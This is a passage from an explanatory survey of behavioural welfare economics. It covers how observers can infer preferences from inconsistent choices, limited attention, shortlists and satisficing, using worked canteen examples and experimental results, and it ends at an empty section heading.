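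An incomplete ranking can also be useful in practice. Psychologists have found that seeing an arbitrary number can affect how much people will pay for something, even though their choices are otherwise orderly. Suppose the most the woman will pay for a bowl of soup varies between €3 and €5, depending on a number she has just seen. P* ranks soup for €2 above no soup, and no soup above soup for €6. Between €3 and €5 it gives no ranking, so a canteen manager who has to set a price knows he can't rely on her choices in that range.

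### Consistent mistakes

A person who always makes the same mistake never reverses it, so P* includes the mistake. If labellers never scroll to the end of long answers, P* can rank a confident opening above a correct conclusion. If a person knows what would make her happy and always does the opposite, P* ranks the opposite higher.

Bernheim and Rangel answer that the planner should first delete choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Suppose a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the planner should trust the first choice. Their other example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. To justify a deletion, the planner can use evidence other than choices, such as a test of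 what the person knew or research on attention and memory. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation like these and contradicts choices made in sound situations.

Deletions can only add comparisons to P*, because fewer menus remain on which a reversal could occur. But the resulting ranking depends on why the observer deletes a menu. In the decoy example, an observer who thinks the small salad distorted her judgement deletes the menu of three, and P* ranks soup above the large salad. An observer who thinks the small salad helped her judge the portion deletes the first pair, and P* ranks the large salad above soup. An observer can't determine which menu to delete from her four choices alone.

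Deleting menus can also bring back cycles. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the acyclicity proof fails if we trust only choices from pairs on the grounds that simple decisions are less prone to error.

If a person's choices are suspect in nearly every situation, as with severe dementia, few choices are left from which to derive P*. For such cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, and they accept that this is a form of paternalism.

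### Modelling the procedure first

Rubinstein and Salant think the observer should start with a theory of how the person chooses. They assume that she has a stable ranking and that some mental process distorts it. The observer states what the process could do to any given ranking, then keeps every ranking that could have produced what he saw. If none could, he rejects the theory.

In one example, a voter ranks three parties on two occasions. He first reports Left, Centre, Right, and later Centre, Right, Left. Both reports put Centre above Right, which is the only preference P* retains. Suppose the voter's errors can only swap two parties that are neighbours in his true ranking. If a report places a third party between two others, those two must then be in the right order. The first report shows that he prefers Left to Right, and the second that he prefers Centre to Left. His true ranking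 is therefore Centre, Left, Right, which he never reported.

A theory of the errors can even reverse a comparison on which all the reports agree. Rubinstein and Salant consider someone who ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. She puts b above a both times. Now suppose that whenever she reverses two options, she also reverses everything that lies between them in her true ranking. If her true ranking were c, b, a, d, then her second report reversed c and a. Since b lies between them, she should also have put b below a, but she put it above. Every true ranking with b above a fails in a similar way. The only rankings that could have produced both reports are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, which both put a above b.

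*Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) also argues that a policy maker who sees inconsistent choices should use a model of how people choose, though it discusses problems with this.

The main problem is that several models can fit the same behaviour. In another model by Rubinstein and Salant, a website or shop highlights certain options, which moves them up the person's ranking. Suppose c was highlighted on the first occasion and d on the second. The reports then fit a person who prefers b to a and ranks c and d last. Using this model, an observer would conclude that b is better than a, whereas the earlier model leads to the opposite conclusion. He can't decide between the models without knowing what was highlighted, or something else about how the person formed her reports.

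*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) argues that this difficulty is general, because an observer who allows unconventional explanations can usually find many for the same choices. A man who has to divide a prize may always share it equally to avoid guilt, yet be happier if someone else gave him all of it. Asking whether he wants someone else to impose the unequal split doesn't help, because he would feel guilty about agreeing. Some people may also have no underlying ranking to find. A person who works through a checklist can choose systematically, and even satisfy WARP, without one. Bernheim therefore prefers to define welfare directly by choices.

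The economist Robert Sugden similarly criticises most behavioural welfare economics for relying on an "inner rational agent" for which psychology gives no grounds. He defends this claim in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. The criticism applies most directly to an observer who assumes a true ranking behind the errors. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands the criticism.

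The better approach depends on how good the observer's evidence about the procedure is. If the evidence is good, a model of the procedure can recover comparisons that P* leaves out and correct some that P* gets wrong. Otherwise, the model can produce a complete ranking that is no better supported than its opposite, whereas P* at least shows which pairs the choices don't settle.

### The ordering that needs the fewest swaps

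Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ordering that comes closest to a person's choices. For each observed choice, the observer counts the options on the menu that a candidate ordering ranks above the one she took. This is the number of swaps needed to move her pick to the top. He adds up the counts and selects the ordering with the lowest total. For the decoy example, the totals are:

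| Ordering, best first | Swaps |
|---|---|
| soup, large salad, small salad | 1 |
| large salad, soup, small salad | 1 |
| large salad, small salad, soup | 2 |
| soup, small salad, large salad | 3 |
| small salad first, the others in either order | 4 |

Two orderings tie for the fewest swaps. Both rank the small salad worst, but they differ on the order of soup and the large salad, so here the method gives the same answer as P*.

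More data breaks the tie. If the observer sees the pair of soup and large salad nine times and the menu of three once, ranking soup first needs one swap and ranking the large salad first needs nine, so soup comes first. If he sees the menu of three nine times and the pair once, the large salad comes first. The result depends on how often the canteen offers the small salad, which has nothing to do with her tastes. Bernheim and Rangel raise a similar objection to any rule that follows the more frequent choice, and add that a person may judge best in a rare situation.

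Frequencies are a good guide if, in every menu, she is more likely to pick a better option than a worse one. Her true ordering then ranks each menu's options by how often she picks them, so with enough data no other ordering can need fewer swaps. Random slips usually meet this condition, but a decoy can violate it.

*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* contrasts counting swaps with Houtman and Maks's 1985 proposal to find the largest set of observations that fit a single ordering. Their method treats every discarded choice alike, whereas counting swaps makes taking the worst of ten dishes nine times as serious as taking the second best.

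The ordering with the fewest swaps can also contradict a choice the woman never reversed. Suppose she takes salad over the sandwich ten times, the sandwich over soup ten times, soup over salad once, and the sandwich once when all three are available. She has never taken salad when she could have had soup, so soup P* salad. But the ordering salad, sandwich, soup needs only two swaps, and every other ordering needs at least ten. An observer who thinks her one choice of soup over salad was a slip will prefer this ordering, while one who refuses to overrule her without evidence of a mistake will keep P*.

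### Letting people settle their own conflicts

An observer can also show a person two choices that conflict and ask what she wants to do about them. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They gave participants an incentive to report which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to match. This suggests that some reversals are mistakes by the person's own standards, although people who have just endorsed a rule may also want to appear consistent with it.

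Bernheim and Rangel are wary of treating such second thoughts as decisive. A choice between earlier choices is also made in particular circumstances, and it may be no more reliable than the others. If the observer adds it to the record, P* can only lose comparisons. To gain any, he must delete the choice that the labeller rejected, which requires a reason to trust her later choice more. She gives him one if she says she changed her pick because she had missed a paragraph. If she can't say why she changed it, he has learned only that she is willing to pick either answer.

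## What can be inferred when some options were never considered?

Under P, R and P*, any dish the woman left on the counter counts as one she could have taken. But if the sandwich was hidden behind the trays, she did not reject it. In theories of limited attention, she picks the best option in her consideration set, the part of the menu she examines. The observer sees the menu and her choice but not her consideration set.

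Suppose she makes the three choices that form a cycle, and then takes soup when all three dishes are available:

| Menu | She takes |
|---|---|
| soup (x), salad (y) | soup |
| salad (y), sandwich (z) | salad |
| soup (x), sandwich (z) | sandwich |
| soup, salad, sandwich | soup |

P is cyclic here, and it ranks soup and the sandwich each above the other. P* still gives only two rankings, soup above salad and salad above the sandwich.

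### Any ranking fits if attention can be anything

If an observer can assume anything about which dishes she considered, he learns nothing about her preferences from these choices. He can suppose that she considered only the dish she took each time and never compared it with another, so every ranking fits.

He can also assume she was more attentive than that. For any ranking, he can suppose that on each menu she examined her pick and everything ranked below it, which makes her pick the best option she examined. If the ranking from best to worst is sandwich, salad, soup, she overlooked the salad and the sandwich when she took soup from the full menu, but she saw both dishes when she took the sandwich over soup.

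Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, credit this point to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They respond by restricting how a person's consideration set can change between menus, without specifying how she forms it.

### Attention filters and the removal test

Let Γ(A) be the set of options she considers on menu A. Γ is an attention filter if removing an option she doesn't consider leaves her consideration set unchanged:

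y ∉ Γ(A) implies Γ(A) = Γ(A ∖ {y}).

A woman who doesn't know that the canteen has sandwiches can't notice when they sell out. The condition also holds for someone who decides what to examine by weighing the effort against the likely benefit. If she examines only two of four dishes and an unexamined one disappears, she has no reason to start examining the other, since she could have done so before, unless she learns something about the remaining dishes from its absence. Several shopping habits also produce attention filters, such as looking only at the first page of search results, at the three cheapest suppliers, or at the bikes in whichever shop has the widest range.

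The removal test applies the reasoning from de Clippel and Rozen's six menus. If a person chooses x from a menu but something else once y is removed, she must have considered y, so she strictly prefers x to y.

In the canteen, she takes soup from the full menu but switches to the sandwich when there is no salad. She must have seen the salad on the full menu, so she prefers soup to salad. Taking away the sandwich doesn't change her choice of soup, so the observer can't tell whether she had noticed the sandwich. Her choice between two dishes doesn't reveal a preference by itself, because she may have seen only one of them.

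Because her preferences are transitive, the observer can link these comparisons into chains. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that he can infer nothing more. Take any ranking that agrees with all the comparisons from the removal test, and suppose again that she examines her pick and everything ranked below it. Any option she overlooks then ranks above her pick. If removing that option changed her choice, the test would have ranked her pick above it, which contradicts the ranking. Her choice therefore stays the same, and so does her consideration set, as the filter requires. The ranking is thus consistent with her choices. The same argument shows that, on a full domain, her choices fit the theory exactly when the comparisons from the removal test contain no cycle.

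Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, list every combination of a ranking and an attention filter that produces the four canteen choices. There are 11:

- six rank soup first, then salad, then the sandwich;
- three rank soup first, then the sandwich, then salad;
- two rank the sandwich first, then soup, then salad.

The only ranking common to all 11 explanations is soup above salad. P* also ranks salad above the sandwich, but in five of the explanations she likes the sandwich more than the salad and overlooks it when she takes the salad.

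P* can even contradict the removal test. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that sells products a, b, c and d. A shopper likes d best, then a, then c, then b, but she visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. The staff always put b and c there if they have them. The boxes of a and b are too big to share an aisle, and the staff put d in the first aisle only if space remains after they have placed everything else.

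When all four are in stock, she sees b and c and takes c. If b sells out, a moves into the first aisle and she takes a. If c sells out as well, she sees a and d and takes d. From the two switches, the observer infers that c is better than b and that a is better than c, so a is better than b. But she never takes a when b is in stock, because she doesn't see a then, and she takes b when only a and b are in stock. So P* ranks b above a, although she prefers a. Bernheim and Rangel would let an observer who knew about the aisles account for which products she thought she could choose from, but an observer who knows only what was in stock can't make that correction.

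An observer can infer more preferences if he knows which options a person looked at. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention eye-tracking and records of online browsing as sources of this information. If a camera showed that the woman in the canteen looked at the soup before taking the sandwich, the observer would know that she prefers the sandwich to the soup. He already knows that she prefers soup to salad, so this one observation would give him her whole ranking.

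### Competition filters

Some people notice less when there is more to look at. An attention filter can't describe a woman who overlooks the sandwich on a crowded counter but spots it after the canteen removes another dish she had also overlooked. Juan Lleras and colleagues proposed a different condition for such cases in 2017. Γ is a competition filter if an option she considers on a large menu is also one she considers on any smaller menu that contains it:

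x ∈ Γ(A) and x ∈ B ⊂ A imply x ∈ Γ(B).

The bike buyer shows that an attention filter need not satisfy this condition. If one shop stops selling a few models, another may then have the widest range, and she would no longer consider the first shop's remaining bikes.

If she takes x from a large menu, she considered it there, and under a competition filter she still considers it when other options are removed. If she then takes z from the smaller menu, she strictly prefers z to x. In the canteen, she takes soup when all three dishes are offered but the sandwich when only soup and the sandwich are, so she prefers the sandwich to soup. Akgün and Gerasimou find six combinations of a ranking and a competition filter that fit her choices, and all six agree only on this comparison.

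From the same four choices, an observer who assumes an attention filter learns only that soup is better than salad, and one who assumes a competition filter learns only that the sandwich is better than soup. If the observer assumes both conditions, only one explanation from the two lists remains. She likes the sandwich best, then soup, then salad, but overlooks the sandwich whenever the counter has salad. Under this explanation, P* correctly ranks soup above salad but incorrectly ranks salad above the sandwich.

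The two conditions can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the woman takes soup from {soup, salad}, salad from {salad, sandwich} and soup from {soup, sandwich}, but the sandwich when all three are available. Removing either of the other dishes changes her choice, so under an attention filter the sandwich is her favourite. Under a competition filter, she noticed the sandwich in both pairs and turned it down each time, so it is her least favourite.

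Each conclusion has a plausible story behind it. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe someone who searches harder when a decision is difficult. If she finds it hard to choose between soup and salad, she looks around and discovers the sandwich, which she prefers to both. When only one of those two dishes is on the counter, she takes it without looking further. Alternatively, three dishes may be too many for her, so she examines only the nearest one, the sandwich. Both stories fit the same four choices, so the observer can't tell which is right without knowing something about how she searches.

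### Shortlists

A person can also ignore an option she has seen. In the shortlist method that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2007, she applies two criteria in turn, as the holiday traveller did. She eliminates every option that another beats on the first criterion, then chooses the remaining option that no other remaining option beats on the second. Neither criterion has to be transitive or rank every pair.

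The four canteen choices fit this method as well:

1. She takes soup from the full menu, so no dish there strikes out soup.
2. She takes the sandwich from the pair of soup and sandwich, so soup doesn't strike out the sandwich. Both survive the first step, and the second criterion must rank the sandwich above soup.
3. She doesn't take the sandwich from the full menu, so something there must strike it out. That can only be salad.

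Akgün and Gerasimou find 12 pairs of criteria that fit her choices. In all of them, the first criterion eliminates the sandwich when salad is available, and the second ranks the sandwich above soup. Both criteria are transitive in only one of the 12 pairs. In that pair, the first criterion eliminates only the sandwich, and the second ranks the sandwich first, then soup, then salad. This matches the explanation that satisfied both filter conditions, except that she now rejects the sandwich instead of overlooking it.

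| Assumption | Explanations | What they all share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention filter | 11 | soup better than salad |
| Competition filter | 6 | sandwich better than soup |
| Shortlist | 12 | salad strikes out the sandwich; sandwich beats soup at the second step |

Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, prove that this overlap holds for all shortlists whose first criterion is transitive and whose second is a full ranking. Any choices made with such a shortlist could also come from someone whose attention filter lets through only the options that are easiest to examine, and vice versa. So no record of her choices can show whether she ruled out the sandwich or never saw it.

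The difference can matter a lot for her welfare. If the salad hides the sandwich, she would be glad to have someone point it out. If she rules out the sandwich because she has resolved to eat salad rather than bread whenever she can, the first criterion is part of what she wants, and pointing out the sandwich doesn't help her. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that inattention may partly reflect preference, but say that an observer who wants to account for this needs a more definite view of how the chooser forms her consideration sets.

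Intransitive shortlists can differ from attention filters because an option that is struck out can still strike out others. Suppose pasta strikes out salad and salad strikes out soup, but pasta doesn't strike out soup. When all three are available, only pasta survives. Without the salad, soup survives too, and she may choose it. Removing salad can therefore change her choice even though it wasn't on her shortlist, whereas removing an option outside an attention filter can't. Masatlioglu and colleagues use this effect to build a shortlist for five options that no attention filter can reproduce.

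Other choices fit an attention filter but neither of the other two theories. In the earlier decoy example, the woman switched from soup to the large salad when the canteen added a small salad. Suppose the canteen then adds a small soup as a second decoy, and she goes back to the full-sized soup. Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig found such a pattern in 2009. The effect of a single decoy disappeared when each of the two options had one.

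A competition filter can't explain these choices. Since she took the soup from four dishes, she also noticed it among the three, where she took the large salad, so she prefers the large salad. But then she must have noticed the large salad in the pair too, and there she took the soup. A shortlist can't explain the choices either. Nothing on the menu of four strikes out the soup, and nothing on the menu of three strikes out the large salad, so both reach the second step in the pair and on the menu of three, and the same one should win each time. An attention filter is consistent with her choices, and the removal test shows that she prefers each full-sized dish to its own decoy.

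### How often people fit, and how often chance does

We learn little about a particular person from an explanation that fits almost any choices. Carpentiere and Petralia point out that attention filters can explain every possible record of choices from three options. This is because, with three options, only removing a dish from the full menu can trigger the removal test. Every resulting comparison puts the dish picked from the full menu on top, so the comparisons can't form a cycle. The four canteen choices therefore couldn't have counted against the theory.

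With four options, there are 20,736 possible records, or 864 if we treat records that differ only in the names of the options as the same. Of these 864, a single strict ranking explains one and attention filters explain 324, a count that Carpentiere and Petralia take from earlier work.

Akgün and Gerasimou tested the theories on data that Manzini had collected online from members of a social network for knitters. In one experiment, 277 people chose from all 11 possible menus of two or more dresses from a set of four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 of the 26 possible menus from a set of five ponchos, which left out only the menus of three. Everyone received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn in the colour they had chosen.

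A strict ranking explained every choice made by 70.4% of the people who saw dresses and 50.3% of those who saw ponchos. The table covers the other 82 people who saw dresses and 167 who saw ponchos. It shows the share of them that each theory fits perfectly, next to the share it fits among 10,000 simulated people who chose at random.

| Theory | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
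|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention filter | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Competition filter | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |
| Shortlist | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |

For the ponchos, the attention-filter theory's perfect fit is no evidence for it, since the theory also fits every random chooser. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this to the missing three-option menus, whose absence lets the filter take almost any form. For the dresses, the theory fits people's choices much more often than it fits random ones.

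The ranking of the theories depends on how we correct for fits that occur by chance. If we subtract the share of random choosers a theory fits from the share of people it fits, attention filters do best for the dresses, with a difference of 55 percentage points, and competition filters do best for the ponchos, with a difference of 41. If we divide the second share by the first instead, shortlists do best for both, with ratios of about 4 for the dresses and about 32 for the ponchos. But shortlists fit at most one in ten people in either case.

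Akgün and Gerasimou also checked whether a random chooser would be likely to fit each model as well as each person did. Neither kind of filter passed this check for anyone. A single ranking with a few mistakes passed for 68% of the 82 people and 80% of the 167. Many of these knitters may simply have had a ranking and slipped once or twice.

An attention filter that fits a person's choices may not reveal much about what they like. On average, 1,932 combinations of a ranking and a filter fitted each person whose dress choices the theory could explain. Akgün and Gerasimou reduce this average to about eight by discarding a combination if another has the same ranking but lets the person consider more options. This can't rule out a ranking, because it only compares combinations with the same ranking. In the canteen it reduces the 11 explanations to three, one for each ranking that was possible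 before. But for two of the knitters, only one combination was left, so the theory identified their full ranking.

### Requiring at least one comparison

If a person's choices satisfy WARP on a full domain, removing a dish she didn't take never changes her pick, so the removal test never applies. She may have examined every dish or only the one she took. An observer who allows for attention filters therefore learns nothing about the preferences of 70% of the people who chose dresses.

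Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, add the modest assumption that a person considers at least two options whenever the menu has two or more. A choice from a pair then reveals a strict preference, and a choice from a larger menu reveals that the chosen option is better than at least one of the others.

Combining such partial information from several choices can reveal a preference that one choice leaves open. Suppose the woman takes soup from {soup, salad, pasta} and salad from {salad, pasta}. The second choice shows that she prefers salad to pasta. The first shows that she prefers soup to salad or to pasta, and in either case she prefers soup to pasta.

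They tested the assumption on data from an earlier experiment in which 113 students at Waseda University in Japan chose between plans for receiving 2,400 yen in instalments. Each student chose from 20 menus, each containing two to eight of the ten plans. The table shows the results as the minimum number of considered options rises.

| Minimum considered | Students who fit | Random choosers who fit | Average share of comparisons recovered |
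|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any attention filter) | 100% | 96% | about 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| 8 (full attention) | 34% | 0% | 63% |

With no minimum, the observer recovers no comparisons for 63% of the students. With a minimum of two, the observer recovers at least five of the 45 possible comparisons for every student, and nine on average. Almost every student still fits the model.

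But the people in question may not consider both options in every pair. The woman in the canteen chooses in a cycle across the three pairs, so no ranking could explain her choices if she compared both dishes each time. Either she sometimes sees only one dish, or she isn't picking the best of what she sees. An observer who expects people to miss one of two options can't use pairs in this way.

### Attention that varies from one occasion to the next

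A shopper may notice different products on her phone and on her laptop, so she may choose differently from the same menu. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, extend the removal test to choice frequencies. They assume that the person has a fixed strict ranking but that her consideration set is random, with probabilities that depend on the menu. Under their condition, monotonic attention, removing an option never makes a consideration set without that option less likely. Ordinary attention filters satisfy this condition, and so do mixtures of them, such as when the shopper uses a different filter on each device.

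It follows that if she takes a less often once b is no longer available, she prefers a to b. Removing b leaves each consideration set without b at least as likely as before, so the times she takes a without considering b can't become rarer. If she takes a less often overall, she must sometimes have considered b in the larger menu and taken a anyway.

Luce's rule could never produce such a fall, because under that rule removing an option makes every remaining option more likely to be chosen. Monotonic attention allows the fall but still rules out some behaviour. Suppose that, when offered two dishes, the woman always chooses soup over salad, salad over the sandwich and the sandwich over soup. She can take her least favourite dish from the full menu only when she considers nothing else. If she sometimes did so, she would be at least as likely to consider that dish alone on a smaller menu, and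 would sometimes choose it over each of the other two. But every dish always loses to one of the others, so there must be at least one dish, her least favourite, that she never takes from the full menu.

Cattaneo and colleagues show with an invented online shopper how a more specific theory of attention can mislead. She likes product c best, then a, then b. For 85% of her searches she uses an engine that lists b first, then a, then c. It shows three products on her laptop (20% of all searches), two on her tablet (50%) and one on her phone (15%). She does the other 15% on a second engine, which shows her a and c if a is available, just a if c is missing, and just b if a is missing. Her choices are:

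| Product | From a, b, c | From a, b | From a, c | From b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 85% | 15% | – |
| b | 15% | 15% | – | 30% |
| c | 35% | – | 85% | 70% |

When b is removed from the full menu, she chooses a 15% of the time instead of 50%, because c now appears on her tablet. The observer correctly infers that she prefers a to b, but he can't rank c against either.

An observer who wants a full ranking might assume logit attention, in which each possible consideration set has a fixed weight and its probability on a menu is proportional to that weight. Her choices fit this theory perfectly, but only if she ranks a first, b second and c last. The observer would therefore conclude that she likes c least, although it is actually her favorite product.

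## What do choices reveal when people search in order and stop at good enough?

A person with limited attention may overlook a dish for any reason, but a satisficer, like the woman who stopped at the soup, overlooks every dish after the first acceptable one. If she always sees the dishes in the same order, her choices can be perfectly consistent and still imply the wrong ranking of the acceptable dishes.

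### A threshold instead of a maximum

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people may sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of giving each its own value. The boundary between the two is the person's aspiration level. His example is a man selling a house who will accept $15,000 or more. The man would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he may have to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next.

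A threshold also saves effort. Simon tried the idea on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to a clearly won game. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play out of roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves.

Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) explain in *Simon's bounded rationality* that people can also set a separate threshold for each thing they care about. If the woman wants a dish that is warm enough and healthy enough, she can choose one without deciding how much warmth is worth how much health.

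### Choosing from a list

*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) replaces the menu with a list of the same options in a particular order. Their satisficer takes the first option that reaches her threshold, or the last option on the list if none does.

A satisficer's choices have a property that Rubinstein and Salant call partition independence. If she splits a list in two, picks from each part and then picks between the two winners, she ends up with the same option as if she had gone through the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant prove that people choose this way exactly when they have a ranking, possibly with ties, and within each group of tied options always take the first or always take the last. A satisficer behaves as if she had only two such groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. She takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option on the list if none is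 satisfactory. An observer could therefore conclude that she values all satisfactory options equally, even if she prefers some to others.

If the order and the threshold never change, her choices also satisfy WARP. We can rank the satisfactory dishes in the order she meets them, followed by the unsatisfactory ones in reverse order. She always takes the available dish ranked highest, so this single strict ordering rationalises all her choices.

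People who find nothing good enough may instead go back to the best option they have seen. Their choices also satisfy WARP, but the unsatisfactory dishes now rank below the satisfactory ones, in order of their true value. From here on, we assume that the woman does this.

### Consistent choices with two mistakes

Suppose the canteen has four dishes, and she always examines them in the order a, b, c, d. They are worth 6, 9, 3 and 8 to her, and her threshold is 5.

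| Menu | She takes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Any menu with a | a | She examines a first, and it is good enough |
| {b, c}, {b, d} or {b, c, d} | b | She examines b first, and it is good enough |
| {c, d} | d | She rejects c and goes on to d |

Her choices reveal the ranking a, b, d, c, but her true ranking is b, d, a, c. Two of the six comparisons are wrong, because she prefers both b and d to a. In six of the 11 menus of two or more dishes, she chooses a dish when a better one is available.

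No test of consistency can detect these mistakes. R, P and P* all give the same wrong ranking, and the ordering that needs the fewest swaps to explain her choices needs none. The removal test never applies, because her choices satisfy WARP. Assuming that she considers at least two dishes makes the error worse, because an observer would then infer from {a, b} that she prefers a. Collecting more choices under the same conditions doesn't help, because she will make the same ones again.

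The number of mistakes depends on how easily she is satisfied:

| Threshold | Ranking her choices reveal | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c, d | 3 |
| 5 | a, b, d, c | 2 |
| 7 | b, d, a, c | 0 |

With a threshold of 7, she rejects a and goes on to b or d if either is available. A fussier person examines more dishes, so her choices reveal more about what she likes.

### What the search order adds

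Suppose the observer knows that she satisfices and knows the order in which she examines the dishes, but doesn't know her threshold or how much she likes each dish. When she takes d from {c, d}, he can infer that c is below her threshold, because she examined c first and kept looking.

She must prefer a, b and d to c, because she took each of them when c was the only alternative. Either the dish she took reached her threshold, which c does not, or neither dish did and she picked the better of the two. But he learns nothing about how she ranks a, b and d against each other. When she took a from {a, b}, she may never have looked at b. All six rankings that put c last fit her choices.

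If he knows the order, he should therefore discard the two wrong comparisons. He also has to discard a correct one, b over d, because he has no better evidence for it than for the other two.

These inferences depend on what she does when nothing is good enough. If she took the last dish, as in Rubinstein and Salant's version, she might have taken d from {c, d} because it came last. He could still infer that a and b are better than c, but not that d is.

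### When the order changes

If the canteen arranges the dishes at random each day, she takes whichever of a, b and d she meets first. Over many lunches, the observer sees her take each of them when the others are available, but never c. P* ranks a, b and d above c but does not rank them against one another. R also ranks them above c, but as tied with one another.

He would be wrong to conclude from the tie that she values the three dishes equally, but he couldn't tell that from her choices. Rubinstein and Salant prove that if a person's choices from lists satisfy partition independence, then the options the person chooses from each menu under at least one order satisfy WARP. An observer who doesn't know that the order matters would see a consistent person with many ties.

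Choice frequencies give the same impression. If every order is equally likely, she takes each dish half the time from any pair of a, b and d, and a third of the time when all three are available. Luce's rule reproduces these frequencies with equal rewards for the three dishes, although they are worth 6, 9 and 8 to her. The fit keeps improving as the reward gap between each of them and c widens, so no finite gap fits best.

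The observer can distinguish satisficing from real indifference by offering dish a with and without a free bread roll. Someone who is indifferent between a, b and d but likes bread would always take the version with the roll, while a satisficer would take whichever version she came to first.

Further errors can arise when some orders occur more often than others. Suppose the canteen uses only two arrangements, a, b, d and d, b, a, each half the time. From any pair, she takes each dish equally often. From all three, she takes a or d, each half the time, but never b, her favourite. Rubinstein and Salant use two opposite orders in this way to show that how often someone chooses each option from pairs may not predict their choices from larger menus.

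The removal test for frequencies doesn't help here. Rubinstein and Salant show that removing one option never makes another be chosen less often if choices satisfy partition independence and the chance of each order doesn't depend on which options are available.

### Watching people change their selection

An observer can learn more by recording which option a person would take at each moment while she decides. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, call such a record choice-process data.

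Caplin and Dean assume that a person examines options one after another, remembers them all and always holds the best one so far. If she switches from soup to salad, she must have known about the soup when she chose the salad, so she strictly prefers the salad. If she later switches back to the soup, her behaviour contradicts the assumption. Leaving aside ties, Caplin and Dean prove that the data fit this kind of search exactly when the preferences revealed by switches contain no cycle.

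How much her switches reveal about the four dishes again depends on her threshold. Suppose she meets them in the order c, a, d, b. If her threshold is 8.5, she holds each dish in turn and stops at b, so one lunch reveals her whole ranking. If her threshold is 5, she switches from c to a and stops. Over many lunches in random orders, her switches would reveal only that a, b and d are better than c. The observer already inferred this from her final choices when he knew the search order, but with switches he doesn't need to know the order. He still can't rank the satisfactory dishes, because she never switches away from one.

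If the observer also knows that she stops at a fixed threshold, her final choices can become informative. A dish she held and then gave up must be below her threshold. If she ends up with that dish at another lunch, no dish on that menu can have reached the threshold. She must then have examined the whole menu, so she likes that dish better than the others on it.

If he had no choice-process data and knew nothing about the order in which she searches, he could not test whether she searches this way, because any record of final choices would be consistent with it.

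A default option offers another check. Suppose a server hands the woman a tray with one dish already on it, and she examines that dish first. If it reaches her threshold, she always keeps it. If it doesn't, making it the default doesn't change whether she takes it, because either way she takes it only if it is the best dish available.

### An experiment with known values

With canteen meals, the observer can't check whether a person missed the best option, because he doesn't know her tastes. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) solved this problem by using amounts of money as the options. Each amount was written in words as additions and subtractions, so participants had to work out what it was worth. Menus contained 10, 20 or 40 amounts, each with either three or seven operations. Most amounts were small, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35.

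In the ordinary version, 22 students at New York University made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the highest amount in almost 38% of rounds and gave up $3.12 per round on average, or 17% of the best prize.

In another version, 76 students chose from 1,066 menus and could change their selection as often as they liked for two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment from that time, and the round was worth the amount the student had selected at that moment, so students had a reason to always keep the best amount they had found selected. The table shows how often they missed the best amount, and the thresholds estimated from the version that recorded provisional choices.

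| Amounts on the menu | Operations in each | Missed best, ordinary version | Missed best, provisional choices recorded | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

Switches were a much better guide to value than final choices. With three operations, 94–97% of selections were consistent with moving to higher amounts, compared with 82–86% with seven. Even on the hardest menus, where students usually missed the best amount, most of their switches were improvements. But the rest were mistakes, so an observer can't treat every switch as proof of a preference when options are hard to evaluate.

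To estimate the thresholds, Caplin and colleagues assumed that everyone facing the same kind of menu had the same threshold, apart from random variation. They used data from the 68 students whose switches fitted sequential search better than random switching would. The thresholds correctly described 82–90% of decisions to stop or continue for the simpler sums and 78–81% for the harder ones, compared with 50% by chance.

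Two other explanations fitted less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large amount early would have kept looking, but they stopped quickly. The other explanation is that students examined every amount but made arithmetic errors. Caplin and colleagues estimated how large those errors would have to be and simulated the resulting choices. For 40 amounts with seven operations, the simulated students missed the best one 44% of the time, compared with 81% for real students. Errors that large would also have produced more switches to lower amounts than students made.

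Recording provisional choices may have changed how students searched. Averaged over the six kinds of menu, they missed the best amount 34% of the time in the ordinary version, 40% when Caplin and colleagues added a two-minute limit, and 44% when students were also paid according to their provisional choice at a random moment. Students had less reason to keep searching in the last version, because a better amount found late was unlikely to count.

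### How people searched the screen

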